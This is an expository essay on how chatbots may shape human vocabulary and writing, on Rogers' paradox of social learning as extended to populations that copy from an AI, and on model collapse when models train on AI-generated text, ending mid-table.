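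Random assignment makes this convincing evidence that people can pick up words from a chatbot. The effect was about as large as in studies of conversations between people, so the participants seem to have treated the machine like any other partner. But they had just used those words successfully in a game and were describing the new pictures for a possible future player, so they had good reason to keep using words that had worked. The session was also too short to tell whether anyone would still prefer "mug" a month later.

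Yakura and colleagues found a similar rise in 360,445 academic talks on YouTube, and they cite concurrent work on conference talks with similar results. Speakers often script such talks, so these results are weaker evidence that speech has changed. The podcast study was still a preprint when Liapis and Panagopoulos discussed it in 2026.

### A word can spread without being better

In the reward-network experiment, learners copied machines because the machines scored higher, and those who mastered the strategy earned more points. A person who says "delve" instead of "explore" earns nothing extra, because listeners understand both words. Yakura and colleagues suggest that people hear a chatbot's vocabulary as articulate and authoritative, which would give "delve" some appeal, but the people who use it have not learned anything new about the world.

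Use of "delve" began to fall around mid-2024, when people had begun to mock it as a sign of AI writing and OpenAI had made a newer model, GPT-4o, available for free. Later GPT models used the word less. Some speakers may have avoided the word while others encountered it less often, and the podcast data cannot distinguish these causes. Using the word less did speakers no harm, but if a population forgets the strategy of accepting early losses, its members earn less until someone rediscovers it.

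A rise in a word's frequency is therefore no evidence of a discovery. Researchers can test a technique by comparing the results of people who use it with those of people who don't, but most words can't be tested this way, and a convention can be useful simply because others share it. Professional Go players, whose openings became more alike after AlphaGo, could justify their choices with a program's estimate of their chances of winning, but people have no comparable reason to prefer "showcase" to "show".

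### Are people starting to express themselves alike?

The best evidence that language models make people's writing more alike comes from studies of people who write with a model's help, several of which Liapis and Panagopoulos list. Padmakumar and He found that writing with a model trained to follow instructions made different writers' texts less diverse. Doshi and Hauser found that access to AI-generated ideas made individual stories seem more creative but also more similar to one another. Agarwal and colleagues found that AI suggestions moved Indian participants' writing towards Western styles.

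Doshi and Hauser's findings show how this can happen without anyone intending it. Each writer gets a better story by accepting a suggestion, and the loss of variety is visible only to someone who reads many of the stories together. A popular book can have a similar effect, but a chatbot gives suggestions on every subject, and a few companies supply most of the models.

Retelling might also remove differences of opinion. Ghafouri and Ferrara had language models repeatedly retell a text that presented three views about data privacy. On average, fewer than one of the three views survived 100 steps. The models mostly turned the disagreement into a tidy framework rather than taking a side.

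Other evidence is mixed or points the opposite way. *Human–LLM Collaboration Is Transforming Complexity Metrics in Scientific Texts* (2026) cites a comparison of news articles in which people used a more varied vocabulary than every family of models tested, and a study in which models used a more varied vocabulary than students. The result depends partly on which people researchers compare the models with. Texts can also be similar to one another even if each has a varied vocabulary, because they may all contain the same unusual words.

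People seem to introduce more variation than ChatGPT when they retell a story (Breithaupt, Otenen and colleagues, 2024, *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story*). According to *Redefining Cognitive Domains in the Era of ChatGPT*, 55–60% of the words and concepts in each human retelling were new. If models take over more of the retelling, some of that variation may disappear, although much of it may be forgetting and error.

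The podcast study is weaker evidence of uniformity than it seems, because a rare word that becomes more common can increase variety. Suppose 90% of speakers say "explore" and 10% say "delve". The probability that two randomly chosen speakers use the same word is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. If "delve" rises to 20%, the probability falls to 0.68. Uniformity starts to increase only once the new word is more common than the old one, and "delve" went out of fashion long before that.

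Language models make assisted writing more alike, at least within the single sessions and limited samples that most of these studies cover. It is much less certain whether people also become more alike when they speak or write on their own. A direct test would measure how similar people's unassisted language is to that of others, rather than count the words chatbots favour. It would follow the same people for years and compare heavy and light users of chatbots.

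## Rogers' model of copying, without and with an AI

When knowledge about the world goes out of date, somebody has to make the effort to find out what has replaced it. *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (Rogers, 1988) considers a population in which some people make that effort and others copy. Social scientists disagreed about how far natural selection constrains culture, and Rogers used this thought experiment to show that selection can favour ways of passing on culture that do the population no good.

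### Learners and copiers in a changing world

McElreath and Henrich (2006), in *Modeling Cultural Evolution*, present a very simple version of the model. In each generation, exactly one behaviour is right, such as the resting time for dough that suits the current wheat. The right behaviour brings a benefit of b. An individual learner always finds it but loses c by experimenting, so ends up with b − c. A copier avoids this loss by imitating a random adult from the previous generation. Between generations, the world changes with probability u, which makes every existing behaviour wrong.

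Children inherit their parents' way of learning, and people with higher payoffs have more children. The argument also works if people switch to whichever way of learning has the higher payoff, which is the more natural interpretation when they copy an AI.

Let p be the share of copiers and S the long-run probability that a copier is right. For that, the world must not have changed since the previous generation, which has probability 1 − u. The person copied must also have been right, which is certain for a learner and has probability S for another copier. Therefore

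S = (1 − u) × [(1 − p) + p × S]

and solving for S gives

S = (1 − u)(1 − p) / (1 − p(1 − u))

Suppose b is 10, c is 4 and u is 0.1. A learner always earns 6. A copier earns 10 × S, which depends on how many others copy:

| Share of copiers | Chance that a copier is right | Copier's payoff | Learner's payoff | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0% | 0.90 | 9.0 | 6 | 6.0 |
| 56% (5/9) | 0.80 | 8.0 | 6 | 7.1 |
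| 83% (5/6) | 0.60 | 6.0 | 6 | 6.0 |
| 95% | 0.31 | 3.1 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | none left | 0 |

The first copier does very well, because everybody they could copy has just tested the behaviour. As copying spreads, copiers increasingly copy other copiers. When five people in six are copiers, a piece of knowledge has on average passed through six copies since somebody last tested it, with a 10% risk at each copy that the world had changed. Copiers and learners then both earn 6, so neither group grows. If a few more people start copying, copiers earn less than that and their number falls again.

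Rogers' paradox is that everybody averages 6 at this equilibrium, the same as if nobody had ever copied. The population would be best off with about 56% copiers, but it cannot stay there, because a copier would average 8 and a learner only 6. *Model 18*, a chapter of an online tutorial that rebuilds Rogers' model in code, compares copiers to birds that follow other birds and eat the food they find. Copiers add nothing to the population's knowledge, just as these birds add nothing to the flock's food supply.

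If everybody learns alone, 100% of people are right, compared with only about 67% in the mixed population. The two populations still do equally well on average, because copiers gain exactly as much by not experimenting as they lose through mistakes. McElreath and Henrich warn that an observer who looks only at behaviour, and not at what it took to acquire it, would wrongly conclude that the individual learners were doing better.

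A more stable world doesn't help either. At equilibrium copiers and learners do equally well, so S is 1 − c/b, or 0.6 in the example, whatever the value of u. If the world changes in only 1% of generations, the share of learners falls from 17% to 1.5%. Knowledge would have improved if the share of learners had stayed the same, but the drop in learning cancels the gain.

Researchers call this a paradox because it conflicts with what people have achieved. In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) point out that in the last 60,000 years humans have spread over a wider range than any other land species, and they argue that social learning was essential to this. It is hard to see how social learning could have been essential if copying brings no gain, as in Rogers' model.

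### What happens if nobody learns

If p is 1, the formula gives S = 0, but the population takes time to get there. Each generation copies the last, so the probability of being right falls by 10% a generation. If everybody starts out right, that probability is below one half after seven generations and below 10% after 22.

These figures are averages over many such populations. In any one of them, everybody has the right behaviour until the world first changes, which takes ten generations on average. Until then, the population looks better off than one full of learners, because its members behave correctly without having to experiment. After the change, everybody is wrong and stays wrong, because nobody is left who learns by experiment.

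This decay is different from the paradox, in which learners and copiers settle into a stable mix that does no better than learning alone. The mix is stable because learners do better than copiers whenever copying becomes too common. Even if 99% of people copy, about 8% of copiers are right, and a learner earns 6 while a copier earns 0.8, so learning spreads again. The decay to nothing happens only if the learners disappear and cannot come back, for example because nobody remembers how to run the experiments or can afford to. The distinction matters for any comparison with model collapse, the loss of diversity and accuracy in models trained on model output.

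In simulations, the stable mix of learners and copiers also varies from one generation to the next. *Model 18* uses individual learners who find the right behaviour only half the time. The formula predicts 83% copiers for these settings, and the simulated share swings around roughly that level. After each change in the world, learners do better and increase. The longer the world then stays the same, the more right behaviour there is to copy, and copiers increase again. The paradox depends on knowledge going out of date. When the tutorial switches off changes in the world, copiers take over almost completely and average fitness rises well above that of individual learners.

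### What copying must do to help everyone

Boyd and Richerson showed in *Why does culture increase human adaptability?* (1995) that Rogers' result holds in a wide range of models as long as the only benefit of copying is that copiers avoid the loss of fitness that comes with learning for themselves. Copying raises average fitness only if it also reduces that loss for individual learners or makes their learning more accurate.

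One way is to let people learn for themselves when it is easy and copy when it is hard. Suppose that in each generation learning lowers the payoff by 1 for a random half of the population and by 7 for the other half. The average reduction is still 4, so if everybody learns, the average payoff is still 6. If the first half learn and the others copy, p is 0.5 and a copier is right 82% of the time. Learners then get 9, copiers get 8.2, and the population averages 8.6. This arrangement is also stable, because anyone who switched between learning and copying would get less. Copying now raises the average payoff because people copy only when learning is hard.

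Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical social learning*, proposed another solution. A critical learner copies first and learns alone only if the copy proves unsatisfactory. Take the example where learning alone lowers the payoff by a fixed 4, and suppose that everybody is a critical learner and can recognise a failed copy without lowering their payoff. Everybody then ends each generation with the right behaviour. In nine generations out of ten the world has not changed, so everybody copies the right behaviour from the previous generation and gets the full payoff of 10. In the tenth, every copy fails and everybody has to learn alone, which leaves 6. The average is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6.

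Enquist and colleagues report that critical learning always beats pure copying and typically beats pure individual learning. Once it is common, other strategies can't displace it unless copying is very inaccurate, the environment is very changeable or copying carries a much larger fitness penalty than individual learning. In *Model 18*, critical learners do better as they become more common, whereas pure copiers do worse. This is because learners in the tutorial often fail, and critical learners leave more correct behaviour for the next generation to copy.

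### The price of checking

The figure of 9.6 assumes that checking whether a copied behaviour works does not reduce the payoff. If checking lowers it by k, the average in an all-critical population is 9.6 − k. Someone in that population who copies without checking is right 90% of the time, because everybody else has checked, and so earns 9. Copying without checking therefore earns more if k is greater than 0.6.

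At k = 1, for instance, the population settles at 56% critical learners and 44% blind copiers, all earning about 8.3. That is well above 6 but below the 8.6 they would all earn if everyone checked. The gain shrinks as checking becomes more burdensome, and at k = 2.4 everybody is back at 6. This is Rogers' problem again, with people now copying those who check instead of those who experiment.

McElreath and Henrich go further and argue that gullibility can be an adaptation. They note that agricultural scientists find it hard to work out which crops to plant and in what proportions, so a farmer who lives off the harvest can hardly risk running the experiments. Students likewise accept much of what they hear about difficult subjects because they could not check it alone. On this view, people who believe what they are told may be sensibly saving effort, even though they will sometimes be wrong.

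Critical learning should solve Rogers' problem much better in fields where results are easy to check, whether people learn from each other or from an AI. Anyone can check a loaf of bread by tasting it, but checking advice about a pension may take thirty years.

### An AI that knows what the average person knows

Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025), in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, add an AI to the population. They reason that language models have learned from nearly everything people have written on the web and that people increasingly learn from these models, so each copies from the other.

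The simulation has 1,000 agents, which stand for people. At each step the world changes with probability 0.01, and when it does, everyone's behaviour becomes wrong. An agent whose behaviour suits the current world is "adapted" and survives the step with probability 0.93; the others survive with probability 0.85. New agents replace the dead and usually inherit a survivor's way of learning. An individual learner would succeed with probability 0.66, but a learning penalty of 0.05 lowers this to 0.95 × 0.66 = 0.627. Copying has no penalty, but works only if the copied agent was adapted.

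Consulting the AI also carries no penalty. At the end of each step, the AI takes on the population's average level of adaptation. If 58% of agents are adapted, an agent who consults the AI at the next step becomes adapted with probability 0.58. Collins and colleagues measure "collective world understanding", the share of adapted agents, over 200,000 steps and average it over the last 50,000.

With individual learning alone, the result is 0.58 (0.627 × 0.93). It stays at 0.58 when agents can also copy one another, and when the AI is added. Making it harder or less reliable to copy people, which makes the AI a better option by comparison, doesn't change the result either.

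An agent who copies a random person has a chance of success equal to the population's average, apart from the small risk that the world has just changed. An agent who asks the AI has the same chance. The AI gives agents another way to get the same information, but it adds no new test of the world. Its only advantage could be that asking it takes less effort than copying a person, and reducing the effort of copying does not help in Rogers' model.

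Collins and colleagues also include formulas for the average, but under these formulas, with the stated values, copiers have a lower expected score than individual learners at every mix of the two, so copying would die out instead of coexisting with individual learning. The evidence for a mixed equilibrium, and for the effects of the changes the researchers tried next, comes from the simulations.

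### Deciding when to ask and when to disagree

Collins and colleagues first let people avoid the AI whenever its expected success was below that of individual learning. The simulation did this by making the AI unavailable at those times. People relied on the AI much less, but the long-run average did not change.

This is probably because the AI has no independent knowledge. It reflects what people achieved a step earlier, so when people do badly, it does badly too. The rule keeps an individual from consulting the AI at a bad moment, but the individual must then learn alone, with the usual success rate, and the AI can do little more than match that rate. Collins and colleagues compare the result with strategies in Boyd and Richerson's work that help the individual without helping the group.

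They then let people look at the AI's answer first and learn for themselves if it failed, which is Enquist and colleagues' critical social learning. This raised the average. The probability of ending up adapted is

1 − (1 − chance that the AI is right) × (1 − chance that own learning succeeds)

Starting from an AI that is right 58% of the time, this gives an average of 1 − 0.42 × 0.373 = 0.84. The AI is then right 84% of the time, so the next step gives 0.94 and the one after that 0.98, if one ignores deaths and changes in the world. People's corrections improve the AI, so they have less to correct at later steps. A change in the world resets the process. This fits the simulations, in which overriding the AI helped at every rate of change tested, but helped less when the world changed at half of all steps than when it changed at one in a hundred.

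The two rules require different information. A person needs to know how good the AI is on average to decide whether to ask it, but to override it successfully she needs to know whether a particular answer is wrong. That is much more useful to know and much harder to find out, and the simulation assumes that agents can tell.

Yet Collins and colleagues themselves cite research suggesting that people may believe a model's output is correct when it isn't. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which they also cite, requires that users be able to "disregard, override, or reverse" an AI system's output. Critical learning requires this ability, but people who cannot recognise a wrong answer have no reason to use it.

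### Updating the AI, and letting it learn from the world

In the basic simulation the AI updates at every step, which no developer could afford with a large model. Collins and colleagues varied the probability of an update in a population whose members already override wrong answers. Above a certain frequency, more updates made almost no difference. Updating too rarely lowered the average, especially when the world changed faster.

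Suppose an update every ten steps brings the AI fully up to date. If the world changes with probability 0.01 per step, the AI is out of date about 4% of the time. If the probability is 0.1, it is out of date about 35% of the time. The right schedule therefore depends on the subject. A model that recommends restaurants needs retraining more often than one that explains the rules of chess, which can go for years without it. Collins and colleagues suggest updating when something surprising happens, such as snow in Boston in June, instead of at fixed intervals.

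More frequent updates only bring the AI closer to what people already know, so the researchers also let it learn from the world directly, as a program does when it plays games against itself or runs code to see whether it works. They varied how many resources this learning took and how often it succeeded. When it took few resources and usually succeeded, the average rose substantially, even if people accepted the AI's answers without question.

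When the AI's own learning took few resources but often failed, the average could fall. The AI then frequently learned for itself, reached wrong conclusions and passed them on. An error in the AI reaches everyone who consults it, whereas a baker's failed experiment misleads only the few people who copy that baker. Checking the AI's answers largely protected people. It therefore mattered most when the AI's own learning took many resources or was unreliable, and much less when that learning took few resources and was accurate.

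This result fits Go, where programs could learn easily and reliably through self-play and professionals gained from copying them. Current language models, which learn from both human text and checkable tasks, lie between those programs and an AI that only averages. The model suggests that language models will add most to human knowledge in subjects where reliable checks exist.

### When using the AI makes people worse learners

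Collins and colleagues then dropped the assumption that an agent who stops using the AI can learn alone as well as before. Each time an agent learns from the AI, the agent's chance of success in individual learning is multiplied by 0.9, so seven consultations reduce it from 0.627 to 0.30.

If the AI was the only source to copy from, the population's average ended up lower than under critical learning without this loss of skill. A critical learner falls back on her own experiments when the AI is wrong, but in this version frequent use of the AI makes her worse at learning from them. The AI then gets worse too, because it copies people.

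The outcome was much better when agents could also learn from other people, which carried a larger penalty than learning from the AI but caused no loss of skill. Over time the population shifted towards human teachers, and the average stayed high. In another run, the population began in the poor state and recovered after the researchers phased out the AI. Individuals never regain lost skill in this model, so the recovery presumably came from new agents who had not lost theirs. Real people may be able to recover lost skills through practice, which would make the problem less serious than in the simulation.

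The factor of 0.9 is an assumption, and nobody has measured a general rate at which AI use erodes learning. The factor could be above 1 in some cases, as it apparently was for the Go professionals who trained with AI. Collins and colleagues suggest exploring such positive feedback in later models. Their simulation shows that if the loss were real and large, the availability of other teachers would matter a great deal.

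### Several AI systems and a guide

*When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* (Bhatt, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) extends the simulation to three AI systems. One averages over the people who copied at the previous step, another over those who learned individually, and the third over everyone. People now differ in how well they learn individually. Each person can learn individually, from another person or from one of the three systems.

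When agents chose at random, the average settled at 0.578, almost the same as before. Bhatt and colleagues then added an "orchestrator", a program that tracks how well each source performs and assigns every agent the best one available. The average rose to 0.926, even though each person could copy only ten near neighbours and one of the AI systems was always unavailable. The researchers conclude that orchestration resolves Rogers' paradox.

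The gain is large, but having several AI systems probably contributes little to it. If 58% of people are adapted, the chance that at least one of ten neighbours is adapted is 99.98%. An orchestrator that could identify an adapted neighbour would need no AI systems, whereas an average can never be better than the best of the people in it. So the simulation seems to show how valuable it is to know whom to copy, as did the reward-network experiment, where learners could see the scores of possible teachers.

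A more serious problem is that the simulated world hardly ever changes under the settings in the paper's appendix. The probability of a change is 0.0001 per step and a run lasts 4,000 steps, so the expected number of changes is 0.4 and about two-thirds of runs would contain none. But Rogers' paradox depends on change, and pure copying can also beat individual learning in a world that stays the same. The appendix also has agents in the baseline learning only individually, whereas in the main text they can copy people or AI systems at random, though the appendix adds that a mixture gives the same baseline. It is therefore unclear how much of the rise from 0.578 to 0.926 comes from the orchestrator and how much from the lack of change.

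Bhatt and colleagues also tested their idea on people. Participants answered 60 multiple-choice mathematics questions, with 10 points for each correct answer. They could lose 3 points to hand a question to a language model, or 7 points to hand it to a simulated human helper. They then had to accept whichever answer they were given.

| Condition (20 participants each) | Correct answers |
|---|---|
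| No helpers | 59% |
| Helpers, with free choice | 58% |
| Helpers, with suggestions about which to use | 61% |
| Suggestions, and a forced handover after a mistake | 65% |

The standard errors are 3 to 4 points, so none of these differences is certain. The first remedy that Collins and colleagues tried assumed that people know when to consult an AI, and the differences give some reason to doubt this. Only the rule that sometimes took the choice away seems to have helped noticeably, and the researchers think it may have worked by making participants more alert. The language model was also no better than the average participant except in college mathematics, so there was little to gain from choosing well. A stronger model could give quite different results.

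### More than one right answer

In all these models, one behaviour is right for everybody. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that human societies are too diverse for this to hold, and that an average can hide who benefits.

Suppose 80% of households in a village have an oven that needs long-rested dough, 20% have one that needs briefly rested dough, and everyone knows what suits their own oven. If a newcomer asks an AI that gives each answer as often as the villagers do, the advice will be right 80% of the time for the common oven and 20% of the time for the rare one. Copying a neighbour with the same oven would work every time. The AI usually gives owners of the rare oven the wrong answer even though every villager is right about their own, and updating it more often would not help. Real training data make this worse because they over-represent some groups.

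People also learn many things, and a change in the world rarely makes all of their knowledge useless. *Model 18* lists both points among the model's limits. These facts probably make sudden collapse less likely, since a baker whose recipe stops working still knows how to heat an oven. But people still have an incentive to leave the testing to others. Modellers have reproduced the paradox in populations where improvements accumulate, and some strategies that resolve it in the simple model fail to evolve in those populations.

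### Copying the best instead of anyone

Copiers in Rogers' model choose whom to copy at random, whereas real people look for someone successful. If copiers in the example with b = 10 could always find someone who was right in the previous generation, they would earn 9 no matter how many others copied. One learner among a hundred people would be enough to give the rest someone to copy, and the average payoff would be close to 9.

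The learner, however, would still earn only 6 and so have reason to stop. Selective copying therefore makes the population richer but also brings it closer to having no learners. If the last one stops, everybody does well until the world changes and then loses everything, unless somebody starts to experiment again. The copiers could prevent this if each of the 99 gave the learner 0.03, which would make its earnings about equal to theirs. In the model, then, a population can manage with very few learners if it can recognise them and is willing to pay them.

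Where people live also affects whom they can copy. In models with spatial structure, pure copying sometimes raises average fitness. Under other conditions, it spreads even though it lowers average fitness below that of individual learners, which is a worse outcome than in Rogers' original model.

### An AI that does more than average

The AI in Collins and colleagues' basic simulation is right as often as a randomly chosen person. A real system may instead give the most common answer, as a language model does when it always outputs the most likely word. In a stable world, this would make the AI much more accurate. If a thousand people experiment independently and 63% find the right answer, an AI that reports the most common answer will almost always be right, while the simulated AI would be right 63% of the time.

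After a change, the same AI could do great harm. Suppose the copiers ask the AI in the example with five copiers for every learner. The learners discover the new behaviour at once, but they are only one-sixth of the population. The AI keeps reporting the old behaviour and the copiers follow it, so the old behaviour remains the most common in the next round of training data. The new behaviour stays at 17% until so many people stop trusting the AI that learners become the majority, whereas with random copying it would reach 31% after another generation, then 42%, then 52%.

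Neither version of the model includes an AI that helps people learn for themselves. At Rogers' equilibrium everybody earns b − c, so the average payoff depends on c, the cost of individual learning. If an AI cut that cost from 4 to 2 by designing or running experiments for people, the average payoff would rise from 6 to 8, even if the AI had no information about the right answer. Such an AI would meet Boyd and Richerson's condition. A Go professional who tests a joseki with KataGo comes close to this case. Collins and colleagues kept the human cost of learning fixed, so their simulations cannot show how much such an AI would help.

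## What happens to models trained on AI-generated text

In Rogers' model, copied knowledge fails because the world has changed since somebody last tested it. Knowledge can also disappear even if the world stays the same, when each copier sees only a sample of what the previous one knew. Developers run this risk when they train models on web text that includes the output of earlier models. The result can be model collapse, which *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) compares with the loss in Rogers' model.

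### Ten rolls of a die

Suppose a program learns how a fair die behaves from ten rolls. It counts the faces and builds a new die that shows each face as often as it came up. Each face has a 16% chance, (5/6)^10, of not appearing in ten rolls, so on average about one of the six faces is missing. If the 2 is missing, the new die can never show a 2. A second program that learns from ten rolls of the new die has no evidence that the original die had a 2, and it may lose another face. *RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026) uses nearly the same illustration.

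Let H be the chance that two rolls of a die show different faces, which is 5/6, or 0.83, for a fair die. Rolling the new die amounts to picking one of the ten recorded rolls at random. Two such picks land on the same recorded roll one time in ten, and then they must match. Otherwise they land on two separate rolls of the old die, which differ with probability H. Each generation therefore multiplies the expected diversity by 0.9. With n rolls per generation,

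expected H after t generations = H₀ × (1 − 1/n)^t

Diversity falls to 0.75 after one generation, 0.29 after ten and 0.10 after twenty, and eventually only one face is left. Every face is equally likely to be the last one, whereas in the retelling experiments some kinds of content had an advantage from the start.

The same formula describes genetic drift, the random loss of variants in a small population. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) compares drift to the way rare surnames vanish from small villages even though nothing selects against them.

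Larger samples greatly slow the loss of diversity. With 1,000 rolls per generation, diversity takes about 690 generations to halve, compared with six or seven for ten rolls. But rare cases can disappear even while overall diversity stays high. If a fact appears in one document in 10,000 and a model learns from a random sample of 10,000 documents, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact.

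### The demonstration in *Nature*

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) gave the first prominent demonstration of model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses rare cases, from late collapse, in which its output barely resembles the original data and often varies very little.

They also name two sources of error besides small samples. A model may be too simple for its data, such as a single bell curve fitted to measurements with two peaks. The training procedure may also fail to find the best fit. Each generation's mistakes become part of the next generation's data, where they can add up or partly cancel out. Gilestro later measured both effects in small networks. Networks that generated sequences gave some probability to items absent from their training data, so they collapsed more slowly than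 the die formula predicts. An image generator favoured its most common outputs and collapsed faster.

For their main experiment, Shumailov and colleagues took OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million weights, and trained it further on a set of Wikipedia articles. They then gave the model passages from the articles, had it continue each one, and trained the next model on these continuations. They repeated this for nine generations and ran the chain five times.

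The researchers measured the results by perplexity, which is e raised to the average penalty per word fragment on real text. A perplexity of 34 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely options. Training on the real articles had lowered the perplexity from 115 to 34. When later generations saw none of the original continuations, it rose by roughly 20 to 28 points. The models got only slightly worse when the researchers mixed in a random 10% of the original data for each generation.

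Over successive generations, the models produced more text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, but also a small, growing share that the first model would never have produced. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the first model wrote about revival architecture, while the fifth generation wrote about something "translated into more than 100 languages".

The researchers generated text with beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation instead of drawing one at random. This probably made the collapse worse. Beam search is conformist copying in the strict sense, and it would make unusual wording rarer even if the samples were unlimited. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the loss that any finite sample causes from the loss caused by beam search's bias toward typical text.

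### Adding AI text to the original data

In their harshest condition, Shumailov and colleagues discarded the original data after the first generation. Developers have no reason to do this, since the text people wrote before 2022 still exists. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) therefore compared two ways of training each generation, either on new synthetic data alone or on that data added to all the earlier data. They point out that Meta's training sets grew from 1.4 trillion word fragments for Llama 1 to 15 trillion for Llama 3, presumably with human and machine text accumulating together.

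Suppose each program in the die example learns from all the rolls so far, including the original ten from the fair die, and adds ten of its own. Each new set of ten is a smaller share of the total, so the expected diversity hardly falls after the first few generations.

| What each new die is fitted to | Diversity after 1 generation | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten rolls of the latest die | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
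| Rolls of the latest die only, with ten more each generation | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| All rolls so far, including the first ten | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a similar result for linear regression, which fits straight-line relationships to data. If each generation's data replace the previous data, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations. If the replacement set is larger each time, the error still grows without limit, but only logarithmically. If new data are added to the earlier data instead, the error stays below a fixed bound.

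Their experiments mostly agree. They trained small language models with 9 million to 125 million weights from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and had each model write a new collection of the same size. The models' error on held-out stories rose in every setting when each new collection replaced the earlier data, but stayed the same or fell when the new collection was added to it. Error rose faster when the researchers made the models favour likely words, which supports the suspicion that beam search contributed to the earlier result.

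The "real" data in this experiment were also synthetic, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories. The comparison is still valid, since it only requires a fixed starting collection, but such uniform stories contain few of the rare cases that collapse affects first. The researchers' image generators, trained on photographs of faces, did worse. Their error kept rising slowly even with accumulation, and they apparently stopped producing details such as glasses.

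Accumulation also preserves only what the first collection contained. A face of the die that never came up in the original ten rolls will still be missing after a hundred generations. Similarly, an archive of old text cannot supply facts that nobody had written down when it was collected.

### Several meanings of "collapse"

Results from 2025 seemed to point the other way. Gilestro summarises work by Dohmatob and colleagues, who showed that any lasting share of synthetic data, however small, can keep larger training sets from closing the gap with a model trained on real data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) reports that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse and that larger models can amplify the collapse.

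A simple average shows how a small share of the data could have a lasting effect. If 1% of the measurements in a dataset are too high by 10 units, the average will be too high by about 0.1 units whether there are a thousand measurements or a billion, because adding more data of the same kind reduces random error but doesn't reduce this error.

This is compatible with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' result, because an error that stays below a bound may still never fall to zero. The two groups define "collapse" differently. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' proof, it means that the error grows without limit, while Dohmatob and colleagues count it as collapse when extra data stops helping. Shumailov and colleagues' early collapse requires only the loss of rare cases, which can happen while the average error looks fine. According to Guo and colleagues, a 2025 paper by Schaeffer and colleagues counted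 eight definitions.

This makes it hard to assess general claims that collapse is inevitable or that accumulation avoids it. A developer who wants a reliable summariser may not mind a small constant error, but a linguist who needs a model to retain a rare dialect will care much more about what happens to a few thousand sentences.

### How much fresh human data is enough?

Gilestro's model gives a number for the developer's problem. Each generation learns from n samples of the previous model's output and m verified samples of real data. If the real samples are a small minority, diversity settles at about

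long-run H = H of the real data × 2m / (2m + 1)

How much diversity the model keeps doesn't depend on n, the size of the synthetic set. One real sample per generation preserves two-thirds of the original diversity and ten preserve 95%, whether the model also learns from a thousand synthetic samples or a million. The same rule applies to migration in population genetics, where the diversity a small population keeps depends on the number of migrants rather than their share of the population.

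In the die example, adding one roll of the fair die to ten rolls of the latest die keeps diversity at about 0.54. That is less than the 0.70 from accumulation, but a lost face can now come back.

The rule sounds more reassuring than it is, because overall diversity depends mostly on common items. A batch of m real samples contains an item of frequency p at least once with probability

1 − e^(−mp)

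If a fact appears in one sample in 10,000, a developer needs 10,000 fresh real samples in every generation for a 63% chance of including it at least once, and 30,000 for a 95% chance. The next model may still fail to learn it from a single copy. The real data must also cover the right subject. When Gilestro divided 1,000 items into ten topics and took all the real data from one of them, about half of that topic's rare items survived, compared with 7% when the real data was spread over all ten.

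Trained networks followed the formula only roughly. An image generator that learned from its own output went from thirty kinds of image to one within fifteen generations. It needed about 10% real data to keep all thirty, twice the share that sufficed in the simplest test of the model. Gilestro also notes that researchers who studied squared error in regression found a much higher optimal share of real data, about 60%. They measured the accuracy of the average prediction, whereas Gilestro measured which items survive, so neither figure can serve as a general safety threshold. Both figures also assume that the developer knows which samples are real. If the "verified" samples include AI text, there are fewer real samples than the developer thinks.

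Counting how many rare items survive can also miss changes in the items themselves. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) used small pictures of clothing, with bags as the rare category, and slightly distorted some of the synthetic images between generations, as editing or recompression might do. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated pictures as bags, but the share of the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of its original level. Other items had drifted into the category, while real-looking bags had drifted away from its centre.

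In *Language Generation with Replay*, Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026) ask whether feeding a program its own output can ever make its task impossible. In their game, an opponent secretly picks a language from a known list and reveals valid sentences one at a time. The program wins if, from some point on, everything it produces is valid and new. With "replay", the opponent may also feed back the program's earlier outputs, including invalid ones.

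Whether replay does harm depends on what the program has to achieve. If some fixed number of examples is enough for every language on the list, replay does no harm, and the program needs no extra examples. If the number needed may differ between languages, replay can make success impossible for some infinite lists. Replay does the most damage when the program must commit to a whole language at once, because the program can then fail even with a finite list. Racca and colleagues compare this last case to releasing a model, since anything the released model can write may later turn up in training data.

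The opponent in this game is as hostile as possible, unlike the web. The standard of success is also lenient in one way, because a program wins if it keeps producing valid new sentences, even if it can no longer produce most of the language. A model in early collapse, as Shumailov and colleagues define it, could therefore still pass.

### Collapse as cultural evolution

Unlike the die, language models are biased toward some outputs. Guo and colleagues tested whether iterated learning, the theory behind the experiments with artificial languages, predicts which parts of a language disappear first when a model is trained on its own text.

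The researchers ran ten generations with the pre-trained models LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which each have about 7 billion weights. In each generation, the latest model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. Because every copy started out the same, only the text carried changes forward, much as each human learner starts as a child. The researchers ran every condition five times. They tested grammatical regularity in English, German and Turkish, and the sentence-level measures only in English.

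Guo and colleagues' most distinctive prediction concerns systematicity, the degree to which sentences with similar meanings have similar structures, as in "Mary gave a book to John" and "The teacher gave a prize to the student." Experiments with people by Kirby and colleagues suggest that a language becomes simpler when people have to learn it from few examples, but stays expressive only if they also have to communicate with it. Without communication, Guo and colleagues expected systematicity to rise at first and then fall, whereas under ordinary model collapse it would only fall.

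| Prediction | Result for LLaMA-2 after ten unfiltered generations | Would ordinary collapse predict it too? |
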